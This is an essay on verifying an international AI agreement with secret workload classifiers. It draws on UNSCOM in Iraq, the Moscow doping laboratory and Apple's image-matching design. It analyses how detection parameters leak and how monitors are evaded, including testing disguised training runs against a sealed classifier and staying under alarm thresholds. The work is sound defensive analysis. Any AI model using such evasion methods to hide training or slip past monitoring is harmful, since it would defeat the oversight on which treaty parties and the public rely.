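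If rival states inspect each other, each can keep its classifier at home under its own security service and send only encrypted copies to the neutral data centre. There would be no shared custodian for a spy to recruit, and a leak from one state would not expose another's classifier. However, each state would have to review every rival's program, so two states would need two reviews and ten would need ninety.

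Many of those ten states would also lack the expertise to build a good classifier. This could cause resentment, as a similar inequality did in arms control. SIPRI's 1985 book *Verification* records that many governments were unhappy that verification relied on sophisticated national technology that only some states could afford, and that they preferred an international approach.

An international body could use a single classifier and a single review, but one theft would then compromise every inspection. The body's staff would also come from countries with an interest in the secret. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s found that both sides wanted to read its files.

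Past treaties suggest that who carries out inspections will depend largely on the number of parties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties agreed between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time.

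The larger institutions have permanent staff. About a hundred international civil servants enforce the chemical weapons treaty for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new agency, modelled on the OPCW, for a multilateral AI treaty. It would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

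Such an agency would struggle to keep the people who know its secrets. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years. Anyone who left after helping to build a classifier would know which features it used and which disguises it could detect, and the companies the agency monitored would have good reason to hire that person. The agency would have to replace the parameters whenever a team member left.

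The IAEA's methods suggest a compromise. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) says that the agency keeps states' declarations confidential and also uses information that states volunteer about one another. An AI agency could likewise accept secret classifiers from several members, run them on the same telemetry in a neutral data centre and compare the results. Each state would keep custody of its own parameters, and a classifier that repeatedly flagged one country alone would attract suspicion. Small states without classifiers would still benefit from the results.

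The members would also have to agree on who may study the classifiers' weaknesses. Daley recommends publishing some of this work and giving the sensitive part to a security-cleared or jointly trusted panel, which would keep its methods confidential and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. This works only if both governments trust the panel to protect what it learns.

As of December 2026, the dialogue between the United States and China has not led to an inspectorate. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both countries want warning of each other's progress badly enough to accept limited monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also leave open whether a treaty is politically achievable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has described a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, but its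 advice is not UN policy. Among the experts whose estimates it collected on verification through special hardware, the most optimistic thought production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

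## UNSCOM in Iraq: an international inspectorate that both sides wanted to read

For more than seven years in the 1990s, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) tried to keep its detection methods secret from Iraq, the state it was inspecting. The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, to make sure that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and did not rebuild them. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. The Council would lift its embargo on Iraqi oil only once Iraq had complied. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and the Council replaced the commission a year later.

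Much of the inside evidence comes from one man, Charles Duelfer, an American official on loan from the State Department who was UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993 until it closed. He described its work in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). He later led the Iraq Survey Group, the American, British and Australian team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, so its findings are not an independent check on his memories.

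### What the inspectors had to hide

UNSCOM's most urgent secret was where and when a team would next inspect, because a few hours' warning would let Iraq load documents or equipment onto trucks. UNSCOM also had to protect its sources. Duelfer questioned Iraqis who had left the country, and kept this work from most of the staff. The analytic methods were sensitive too. From late 1995, a small group built a model of the organisations hiding material from the inspectors, and used surprise inspections to test it.

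UNSCOM also had weaknesses to hide. It placed air samplers around Iraq to detect traces of chemical weapons production. Duelfer admits that they sometimes didn't work, but the Iraqis didn't know that, so the samplers still deterred them. When members of the Security Council wanted UNSCOM to explain its methods openly, Duelfer compared UNSCOM to a policeman whose radar gun works only on blue cars. A classifier agency would have similar weaknesses to hide, such as which disguises its classifier is worst at recognising.

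But UNSCOM worked for the Council, and some Council members were friendlier to Iraq than others. Iraqi officials boasted to Duelfer about how much they learned of the Council's private discussions.

### Staff and intelligence on loan

National governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors, and paid them, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM. The UN had few experts of its own on ballistic missiles or nerve agents. The people who understood such weapons mostly worked for governments that had built them or gathered intelligence on them.

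UNSCOM began without maps of Iraq. The United States supplied maps, briefings and a U-2 spy plane. It never charged for the plane, which cost about $7 million a year to operate. Israel shared what it knew about Iraqi missiles and security organisations. American, British, Canadian and Australian officials ran an office in Bahrain, called Gateway, where inspectors could plan surprise visits in secure rooms before flying to Baghdad.

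Inspectors signed a contract that forbade them to take instructions from their governments or share information without permission. When the interviewer asked how much information went home anyway, Duelfer replied, "Frankly, a lot." Some experts served for a week or two and others for several months before returning to their old employers. UNSCOM also gave information away when it asked for help. If it wanted Russia's opinion of an Iraqi engine, for example, it had to let the Russians see it.

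Governments that gave intelligence to the inspectors could also share it with the inspected state. Russia gave UNSCOM good data on the Scud missiles it had supplied to Iraq, but it also invited Iraqi officials to Moscow and went through the figures with them. UNSCOM then had to ask the Russians what they had told the Iraqis.

Over time, UNSCOM needed less help of this kind. Duelfer thinks that by 1995 it knew more about Iraq's weapons programmes than any government outside Iraq. But it still depended on borrowed technology. UNSCOM planned its first inspection aimed at Iraq's concealment system for November 1995, cancelled it because promised American help had not arrived, and carried it out in March 1996. A government whose help is needed for an inspection can delay it and knows about it in advance.

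Unlike the states that lent expertise to UNSCOM, the states that lent it under a mutual agreement on AI would themselves be inspected. The United States and China have much of the necessary expertise, so an American engineer might help build the classifier and then go home knowing how it checks American chips. A state that supplied recordings of disguised training would know which disguises the classifier was trained to recognise, even if none of its citizens saw the finished program.

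### How Iraq anticipated the inspectors

Iraqi officials, known as minders, accompanied every inspection. Sometimes a new inspector got lost on the way to a site, and the minder gave him directions, although the minder was not supposed to know the destination.

Iraq had paid informers inside UNSCOM. In 1995 Hussein Kamal, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, came to question him and brought a Syrian translator from the Baghdad office. Kamal ordered the translator out, explaining that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer never established whether this was the man Iraq had paid, but says he later confirmed beyond doubt that Iraq had paid someone else on the UN payroll.

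UNSCOM could do little to punish an informer. It had no criminal law, and an employee who appealed against dismissal could deny the charge, when the evidence might be the word of a defector in hiding. Managers therefore moved suspects away from sensitive work. Staff on loan were easier to remove, because UNSCOM could ask their government to take them home within two days. An agency that pays its own staff avoids having experts with two employers, but it may find a spy harder to remove. A treaty could help by requiring each member state to make leaking the classifier a crime.

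Duelfer's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) presents the Iraq Survey Group's findings to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI). Its annexes describe how Iraq's intelligence service spied on the UN. One section was responsible for watching international organisations in Iraq, including the inspectors. Technicians monitored inspectors through wiretaps, listening devices and hidden cameras at the Canal Hotel, the UN headquarters in Baghdad. A signals directorate with at least 2,000 staff collected intelligence on the inspectors from 1995 to 1998, and the service's foreign intelligence officers spied on UN missions abroad. The annexes rely heavily on former officials in detention, who often played down their own role and blamed people who were dead or had fled. Captured documents supported some of their testimony.

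This evidence shows more clearly that Iraq tried to learn of inspections in advance than how often it succeeded. The White House under George W. Bush alleged that the Iraqi office responsible for helping inspectors also tipped off the sites, but it made that claim shortly before going to war with Iraq. Duelfer gives the best estimate of Iraq's success, though without a number. He says the Iraqis were very good at anticipating inspections and that UNSCOM surprised them "a few times, maybe".

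Keeping the destination secret also became less useful in 1996, when Ekeus accepted a procedure for sites that Iraq called sensitive, after Iraq had blocked several inspections. Inspectors would wait outside until a senior Iraqi official arrived, which took about an hour and a half around Baghdad and longer elsewhere. They could watch the perimeter in the meantime. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* says that satellites several times recorded Iraqis taking forbidden items out of the back of a building as inspectors entered at the front.

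The longest-lasting leak came from the inspections themselves and required no spy. UNSCOM assumed that only Saddam would order anyone to hide weapons, so it investigated the organisations that reported directly to him. The Iraqis learned more about this reasoning from each visit. According to the *Comprehensive Report*, they then scrambled the signs that they knew inspectors looked for. The report treats it as likely that Iraq avoided the organisations on UNSCOM's chart, but cites no order to do so. A data centre operator could exploit the same kind of leak by noting which workloads attract inspectors.

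Iraq's evasion did not always mean it was hiding weapons. The *Comprehensive Report* concludes that Saddam decided in 1991 to destroy the existing stocks, although Iraq kept some production capacity and lied about its biological programme. The organisations that interested UNSCOM also protected the president's life. One of them ran a laboratory that tested his food, and Iraq had declared the laboratory as trade ministry property. A government might likewise steal a workload classifier to protect a lawful military project rather than to hide forbidden training, so an agency that discovered the theft could not treat it as proof of a violation.

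UNSCOM got some of its best results without surprise inspections. While setting up its monitoring system, it learned from suppliers and Iraqi records that Iraq had imported tons of the material used to grow bacteria, which hospitals buy by the kilogram. Iraq said that ignorant clerks had ordered too much, but in July 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive biological weapons programme. Records of chip sales and electricity use could give an AI agency comparable evidence, and stealing a classifier would not help a state falsify them.

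### American eavesdropping under UN cover

In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam's security forces. UNSCOM itself had begun the eavesdropping to find out how Iraq was hiding material. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial scanners that recorded coded radio messages, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, an American device replaced this slow method in 1998. It sent intercepted messages by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which returned some of them to UNSCOM.

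UNSCOM was therefore collecting evidence it couldn't interpret without help, and a member state decided how much to pass back. The US government confirmed the main outline that month. Duelfer later defended the practice, arguing that listening to radio signals was no different in principle from taking aerial photographs.

The dispute was about what the United States did with the information. According to the Arms Control Association, sources in the office of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its bombing of Iraq in December 1998. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that US officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied that UNSCOM and the United States had worked together to overthrow Saddam. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus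 as chairman, said UNSCOM had "absolutely not" facilitated spying, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, Annan reportedly told his staff that he knew nothing about it.

These statements can be reconciled because the people who hid material from inspectors also guarded Saddam. A recording of their conversations was therefore useful both for inspections and for gathering intelligence on him. Telemetry from AI workloads could also serve both verification and espionage.

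A more serious allegation followed in March. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that American intelligence had built a second eavesdropping system into UNSCOM's equipment without telling its chairmen. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 sites, many with cameras, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman wrote that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and hid antennas in them to intercept ordinary military communications. Those communications had little to do with banned weapons but were valuable to American war planners. The United States wanted its own access in case UNSCOM stopped cooperating.

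The cooperative eavesdropping is an established fact, but the hidden antennas remain a detailed allegation, which Gellman based on unnamed US government employees and classified documents. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. Butler's spokesman said Butler knew nothing of the matter, and the State Department declined to confirm or deny it. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover Iraq's concealment of its weapons.

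Officials also disagreed about whether the United States had placed spies on the teams. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness* quotes a New York Times report of 7 January in which US officials said it had. On the same day, a senior official told other reporters that the Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM and were debriefed afterwards. Duelfer says governments sent people because UNSCOM had asked for them, with one or two late exceptions. That practice would not have kept out the technicians in Gellman's account, since UNSCOM had asked for technical help. Gellman also reported that the CIA had told Duelfer about the hidden system so that headquarters staff would not interfere with it. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

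Washington had judged discovery unlikely, but UNSCOM technicians detected short bursts of radio signals when U-2 planes flew overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and suspected an American operation at the UN headquarters. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans what was going on.

The alleged operation used the agency's equipment as cover for stealing Iraq's secrets, not the agency's own. An AI agency would run a similar risk if one state's engineers installed and repaired its sensors, even if nobody ever stole its classifier.

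### What UNMOVIC changed

In 1999, a UN panel recommended hiring UN employees as inspectors wherever possible and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports. The Council replaced UNSCOM that December with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

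UNMOVIC gave headquarters staff long-term UN contracts and hired inspectors from a roster on short-term contracts. It separated the people who planned inspections from those who analysed the results, and set up a unit to handle outside information. Hans Blix, its Swedish chairman, also insisted that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would receive none in return. UNMOVIC later concluded that an inspection agency must be completely independent and also look independent.

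UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for only a few months before the invasion of March 2003, which was too short to show whether it leaked less than UNSCOM. UN pay removes one reason for loyalty to a government, but an inspector on a short contract will soon need another job, quite possibly with that government. The one-way rule has a limit too, because a state knows what information it gave. A classifier agency could reduce this problem by collecting examples from rival states, adding its own secret ones, and not telling anyone which examples it used.

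Changes in staffing do not protect an agency from hacking by outsiders. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency in The Hague. They had equipment for hacking Wi-Fi networks in the boot of their hire car. The agency had been analysing the nerve agent used that March in Salisbury, England, in an attack that Britain blamed on Russia. The Dutch expelled the officers, who had diplomatic passports, and made the case public in October. Russia denied the hacking charge and called the trip routine. A classifier agency would attract at least as much interest, so its detection parameters should never be on a computer that can be reached wirelessly from outside the building.

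### A leaked inspection and a stolen file

A tip-off about an inspection loses its value once the inspection is over. Iraq therefore had to keep its informers and listening devices working, and each new leak was another chance to catch them. A stolen file of detection parameters, by contrast, would help an evader on every chip the classifier monitors until the custodian replaced the parameters.

The theft would also be harder to notice. UNSCOM could suspect a leak when Iraqi minders already knew the way to secret destinations, and it could arrange for a U-2 to photograph Iraqi convoys forming up to avoid its inspectors. When a disguised training run fools a classifier, the inspectors see the same verdict they would see for honest inference. They would have to look for indirect signs, such as workloads at one site that change abruptly whenever a new version of the classifier comes into use.

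UNSCOM responded to leaks by restricting knowledge of its most sensitive inspections to a small group. Duelfer believes this made Russia and France feel threatened, partly because they feared what inspectors might learn about their past dealings with Iraq. In 1997, Russia proposed that each of the five permanent members of the Security Council have a deputy chairman at UNSCOM, instead of the United States alone. The Council did not agree. The change might have made UNSCOM look fairer, but it would have given four more governments a senior official close to its secrets.

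## The Moscow anti-doping laboratory: a keeper of the tests who worked for the tested

Iraq had to spy on an international body to learn how its inspectors worked. In sport, national laboratories hold the equivalent knowledge, and for several years the Moscow laboratory used it to protect athletes whose doping it was supposed to detect.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits these laboratories. An athlete's urine goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. The laboratory screens the A sample, analyses it more thoroughly if the screen looks suspicious, and opens the B bottle if the athlete asks for a second check. It then enters the result in WADA's central database. The bottles carry numbers instead of names, so the analysts shouldn't know whose urine they are testing.

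The list of banned drugs is public. A cheat gains more from knowing the detection window, the time after a dose during which a laboratory can still find the drug or what the body turns it into. The window depends on the laboratory as well as the drug, because better instruments find smaller traces. The people who develop and run the tests know these windows and roughly what other laboratories can detect. For a workload classifier, the closest equivalent is knowing which disguises pass and by what margin, though the comparison is inexact because disguised training does not become harder to detect as time passes.

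WADA's rules are meant to keep this knowledge away from athletes. According to *The Independent Commission Report #1* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2015), an accredited laboratory must have its own budget, operate independently and refuse samples that don't come from proper doping controls. Its staff must not advise athletes on evasion. But the director certifies in writing that the laboratory follows the code of ethics, so a dishonest director can vouch for himself.

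### Advance tests for the national team

The Moscow laboratory, the only accredited one in Russia, began in 1977 as a place to test athletes before they competed abroad. Such testing is normal, and in other countries an athlete who fails is punished and stays home. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes how Russia's Ministry of Sport instead used the tests to find out whether athletes on drugs would appear clean by the time they competed. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated the laboratory for WADA.

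The chemist Grigory Rodchenkov directed the laboratory. In 2012 his team published a method that let laboratories detect some steroids for much longer after use, and his foreign colleagues recognised it as an important advance. Meanwhile he was developing a mixture of steroids with a short detection window, chosen with the London laboratory's abilities in mind. The first project helped with the second, because the inventor of a better test is the first to know which drugs athletes should stop using.

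Rodchenkov was also an agent of the FSB, Russia's security service, which wanted to know what other WADA laboratories were developing. According to Pound and colleagues, his staff said the FSB questioned them when they came back from international seminars. Russia therefore learned about other countries' tests through a member of the network that shared them.

Before the 2012 Olympics in London, the laboratory tested athletes repeatedly to track how fast the drugs were leaving their bodies. According to McLaren's first report, *The Independent Person Report* (2016), Rodchenkov graded athletes red if they would test positive at the Games and needed replacing, yellow if traces remained but should be gone in time, and green if they could go. McLaren found lists naming 78 athletes, fifteen of whom won medals in London. No Russian tested positive during the Games, although a laboratory in London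 analysed the samples. Ten of the fifteen had lost their medals by the end of 2016, after retests of stored samples and other evidence.

At first, athletes gave samples for these advance tests in official, numbered bottles, so the laboratory had to enter false negatives in WADA's database while storing the bottles that contradicted them. From 2013 it accepted the samples only in unofficial containers, which left no trace in the system. Pound and colleagues learned that Rodchenkov had staff destroy all records of unofficial samples.

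### Positive results that disappeared

The laboratory also protected athletes who failed official tests. When an initial screen looked positive, the analysts stopped work and told the ministry. Russia's anti-doping agency used the bottle number to identify the athlete, and the deputy minister of sport, Yuri Nagornykh, replied "quarantine" if the analysis should continue as the rules required or "save" if the laboratory should report a negative.

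Nagornykh tended to save medal winners and promising athletes. More than half of the orders about Russians were saves, whereas the order for 88% of the foreign athletes was quarantine. The laboratory therefore kept reporting real positives, and to outsiders it appeared to be catching athletes who doped.

McLaren first counted 643 suspicious screens that had gone to the ministry, which he called a minimum because he lacked full access to the laboratory's records. Five months later the count was above 1,000, and the laboratory had reported more than 500 of those screens as negative. McLaren concluded that over 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in the concealment or benefited from it between 2011 and 2015, and he passed on evidence about 695 of them.

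False reporting was much harder at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi because foreign experts worked in the laboratory, so the FSB and the laboratory staff secretly swapped samples at night instead. The swaps took far more people and left physical traces that investigators later found.

### Why the checks did not expose it

Accreditation mainly tests competence. A laboratory has to meet a technical standard and identify what is in samples that WADA sends it. The Moscow laboratory could usually detect the drugs but lied about its results. Pound and colleagues say that its work was below standard before 2007 and improved with training from the accredited laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland. The same skills would have made its private tests more reliable.

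WADA had warnings. In 2012, after witnesses said that Moscow was hiding positives, WADA unexpectedly told the laboratory to send 67 samples to Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew that ten athletes' samples would fail. He replaced the contents of eight A bottles, but nobody in Moscow could then open a B bottle without breaking the cap. Lausanne still found discrepancies in two cases, and Moscow blamed one on a technician who had supposedly dropped a sample. One of the athletes caught, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, wrote to WADA that the Moscow laboratory had swapped A samples and asked it to test all the B bottles, but WADA did not. In March 2013 the Lausanne laboratory destroyed all 67 samples against WADA's instructions. Pound and colleagues did not accept its explanation that this was an administrative misunderstanding.

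A WADA disciplinary committee considered the laboratory's failings in November 2013, three months before the Sochi Olympics. According to Pound and colleagues, there was "a distinct desire" not to withdraw the laboratory's accreditation before the Games, and the committee settled for a temporary solution. In January 2014, Rodchenkov told WADA's science director that he was forced to do things in his job, but would not say what they were.

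WADA's auditors meant their visit in December 2014 to be a surprise, but they needed visas, so the ministry knew about the trip six days before they arrived. The laboratory destroyed 1,417 samples and swapped the contents of others. Even without a warning, the auditors would have found little from earlier in the year, because the rules required laboratories to keep negative samples for only three months.

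### What did expose it

The auditors came because of a documentary that the German broadcaster ARD had aired that month. Its sources included Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for the Russian anti-doping agency, and Yuliya Stepanova, a runner who had secretly recorded her coach. WADA responded to the documentary by setting up the commission led by Richard Pound, and suspended the laboratory the day after the commission's report appeared in November 2015. Rodchenkov left for the United States and told his story to the *New York Times* in May 2016.

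Rodchenkov was an awkward witness. Pound and colleagues had found that he demanded money to hide positives and that his explanation for destroying the samples was not credible. McLaren believed him on the matters under investigation because physical evidence supported him. In one check, an expert examined thirteen bottles under a microscope without being told which one Rodchenkov had said was never opened. The expert found signs of tampering on every bottle except that one.

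The Pound commission had suspected staff of taking bribes, but McLaren concluded that they followed the ministry's orders and would have lost their jobs if they had refused. Both explanations may be true of Rodchenkov. An agency that looks only for bribery could miss a custodian whose employer wants the cheating.

The Russian government has consistently denied wrongdoing (Associated Press, 2025). But it dismissed Nagornykh and two other officials, which McLaren took as implicit confirmation, though a government might also do that to limit the damage. Russian investigators sealed the samples still in Moscow, and McLaren could not obtain them. Ponkin (2016) criticised how McLaren conducted the investigation and the first report's sources, which included news stories and e-mails. McLaren had interviewed nobody living in Russia. Much of the case rested on files that Rodchenkov supplied, but the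 evidence from the bottles and from genetic mismatches in some samples did not depend on his word.

That evidence was stronger against the system than against any one athlete, and McLaren did not claim to have proved individual violations. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled the penalties of 28 Russians accused of doping at Sochi because it found the evidence against each of them insufficient.

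The laboratory's internal database made individual cases easier to prove. A whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the 2015 version, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport*, and WADA retrieved data and samples from Moscow in 2019. Somebody had altered or deleted much of the data by then, but investigators recovered a large amount of it, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*. By April 2026 the investigation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes in 22 sports, The Star's *Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reports. In November 2026 the anti-doping division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport sanctioned four rowers using this evidence, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning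 four rowers*.

### A national office with a classifier

An international agreement on AI might also rely on national offices to run the workload classifier on their own countries' data centres and report the verdicts to an international body. Inspected states would probably prefer this indirect verification, but an office that serves its government can do more damage than someone who steals the classifier's secret parameters.

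Replacing the detection parameters does not protect them from a custodian who works for the inspected state, because the custodian officially receives each new version. The custodian can also suppress alarms, warn sites about visits and destroy recordings, none of which a thief can do with a stolen file.

The office could help operators evade the classifier even without reading its parameters. Suppose it has the classifier in a sealed box that accepts telemetry and returns verdicts, and only one in a thousand disguised training runs gets past it. An operator who tried disguises on inspected chips would set off about a thousand alarms before finding one that worked. The office could record telemetry from a thousand disguised workloads for thirty seconds each, which takes a little over eight hours on one chip, and run it through the box without anyone abroad knowing. It could then check whether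 planned training runs would pass, as Rodchenkov did for Russian athletes, who didn't need to understand the chemistry.

The office could also choose whom to protect. If it reported violations by unimportant companies but suppressed those by a military laboratory, its statistics would still look good.

### Safeguards that might have worked

Sending every sample abroad would have stopped the ministry from turning positives into negatives but, as London showed, not the private tests. Rodchenkov could predict the London results because both laboratories used similar methods. Likewise, if all national offices ran the same classifier, one dishonest office would be enough to reveal how the others judge its country's chips. Analysis abroad works only if the office at home has no classifier or a substantially different one.

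Blind duplicates test whether a custodian reports honestly. WADA could have split some genuine samples, sent the second part to a laboratory in another country under a different number and compared the results. Invented samples would have worked less well. Nagornykh asked coaches and sports officials about an athlete before deciding, so he might have noticed that the athlete had never given the sample. A positive under an unimportant name would also probably have been quarantined and reported correctly.

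Inspectors would need many duplicate urine samples to catch a laboratory that hides positives. If one sample in a hundred is positive and the laboratory hides half of the positives, only one duplicate in 200 exposes a lie, and it takes about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Telemetry is much easier to duplicate, so the inspectors could send all of it to a second office, but the comparison would be difficult to interpret. Two offices with the same classifier should agree exactly, but then both hold the same secret. Offices with different classifiers will sometimes disagree even when both are honest, so the inspectors would have to look for a pattern, such as one site whose alarms the first office never reports.

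A log of every use of the detector is the best protection against private tests. It should record the version and settings as well as the verdict, because a negative result means little if nobody knows what the test looked for. In 2015 WADA's auditors found that the Moscow laboratory had run a narrow set of tests on five blood samples but reported running the full set. A laboratory in Cologne ran the full set and found nothing, so the false report hid no doping that time.

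The custodian must not also keep the log. The laboratory kept its own database, so it could falsify the data to match what it had told WADA, and its later deletions might have succeeded if no earlier copy had existed. The machine running a classifier could send the other parties a cryptographic commitment to each batch of telemetry before it returned a verdict. They could then compare the number of uses with the number of inspections and demand to see the telemetry behind any extra uses.

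This works only if every use goes through that machine. Pound and colleagues found a second laboratory on the outskirts of Moscow, controlled by the city government. They concluded that it had helped to hide positive tests, although the evidence about its equipment was contradictory. A log at the accredited laboratory would not have recorded what happened at the second one. Similarly, a national office that could copy the classifier to another computer could use it there without leaving a record, so the office should send its telemetry to a machine that it cannot open, preferably in another country.

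## Apple's hidden image list: joint generation by bodies in two countries

The Russian government could corrupt the Moscow laboratory because it controlled both the tests and the people who reported them. In August 2021, Apple proposed a detection system with a hidden part that no single government was supposed to be able to change. The system would search photos that people uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Every iPhone would hold a list of those images in a form that its owner could not read. Apple dropped the plan before launch, so nobody knows how the safeguards would have worked in practice, but security researchers examined the design closely.

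Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a blog post by security engineer Eric Rescorla, explains why the list had to be secret. People who knew which images were on it could avoid sharing them, or alter them until they no longer matched. They could also get an enemy investigated by sending innocent-looking pictures that matched.

### How the matching worked

The system compared fingerprints of images instead of the images themselves. A program called NeuralHash turned each image into a short number that was meant to stay the same if somebody resized, cropped or recompressed the image. The system could recognise only copies of images already in a collection, so it would not detect a new photograph of abuse.

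Child-safety organisations would send Apple the fingerprints of images they had collected. Apple would blind each fingerprint by scrambling it with a secret key, then store the result in a table, in a row determined by the original fingerprint. Apple would fill the unused rows with random numbers so that nobody could tell which rows were in use, and then put the table on every iPhone.

When the owner uploaded a photo, the phone would compute the photo's fingerprint, look up the corresponding row and combine the two to make an encryption key. It would lock a small packet of data with this key and send Apple the packet and a number. Apple could use the number and the blinding key to calculate a key of its own. The two keys would be identical, allowing Apple to open the packet, only if the photo matched the entry in that row. This is a form of private set intersection, a technique for finding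 the entries that two collections have in common without revealing the rest.

An opened packet would still reveal little, because it would hold only a small copy of the photo, encrypted with a key specific to the phone, and one share of that key. Apple would need a threshold number of shares, initially thirty, to rebuild the key by secret sharing. Phones would also send dummy packets that opened but contained useless shares, so Apple could not count the real matches below the threshold. Once the real matches passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the small copies with a different fingerprint program, and an employee would look at them before reporting anyone.

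The threshold was meant to protect innocent users. When Apple (2021) tested 100 million ordinary photos, it found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. If false matches occur independently, a threshold of thirty matches meets that target for libraries of up to almost six million photos.

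The same calculation is less reassuring for a workload classifier. A compliant chip would set off almost ninety false alarms a day, so the threshold would have to be about 160 alarms a day to bring the daily chance of flagging it below one in a trillion. An operator who knew that threshold could train openly for more than half an hour a day without reaching it. False alarms from telemetry also aren't independent, because one unusual but compliant program can set them off for hours.

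A more useful feature of Apple's design is that it hid from the phone whether a photo had matched. A workload classifier built this way could hide its results from the operator.

### Two bodies and one public hash

Apple could not check the images behind the fingerprints, because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess them. Apple therefore assumed that somebody might add other images to a collection, by mistake or under pressure. Its system was designed to use an entry only if at least two child-safety organisations, working in separate jurisdictions under different governments, had submitted it independently.

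Under the other custody rule, Apple would include the same finished list in the same operating system for every user worldwide and publish the list's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one entry. Owners could compare this hash with the one shown on their phones. An outside auditor could also visit Apple and verify that the list contained only the overlap between the collections. For this, the child-safety organisations would have to provide a statement about what they had sent, but not the images or the raw fingerprints.

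These rules controlled what went onto the list, but Apple still received all the fingerprints and alone held the blinding key. Anyone who stole that key could have tested any image against the table on any iPhone. Educated Guesswork suggests that a quantum computer might also be able to extract the key, in which case an attacker could save a copy of the table and wait for such a computer. Apple could not have replaced a stolen key quickly, because the table changed only when the operating system did.

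The child-safety organisations also knew the secret. If there were two of them, each already held every entry on the final list. This did no harm because they had no wish to evade the system, but two states that inspect each other might. If those states built a list of recorded training disguises and accepted only those that both had submitted, each would know the whole list and could keep any disguise off it by not submitting it.

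If the list accepted entries from either state, each would have some entries that its rival didn't know, but could also add entries meant to spy on lawful military work. Requiring two approvals protects against false accusations, but it lets each approver veto what the detector can find.

### The objections to Apple's plan

In October 2021, fourteen computer security specialists set out the case against such systems in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that Apple might not be able to maintain its rule under government pressure. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. The specialists also asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. The two countries are separate jurisdictions, so Apple would have to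 accept the list or change its definition.

Close allies might also cooperate by adding each other's chosen images to the list. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* mentions the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain. Requiring two approvals gives more protection when the approvers are rivals, as they would be in an agreement between the United States and China, though both might still welcome a rule that harmed a third country.

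The published hash also had limits. Apple could have put every country's unwanted images on one worldwide list and used its servers to decide which matches counted in which country. All users would then have seen the same hash but been subject to different searches. Users would also have had to trust the phone to report the hash of the list it was actually using. Similarly, an inspected state that compares a classifier's hash with a published one still needs to know that the machine is running that classifier and that nobody filters its verdicts afterwards.

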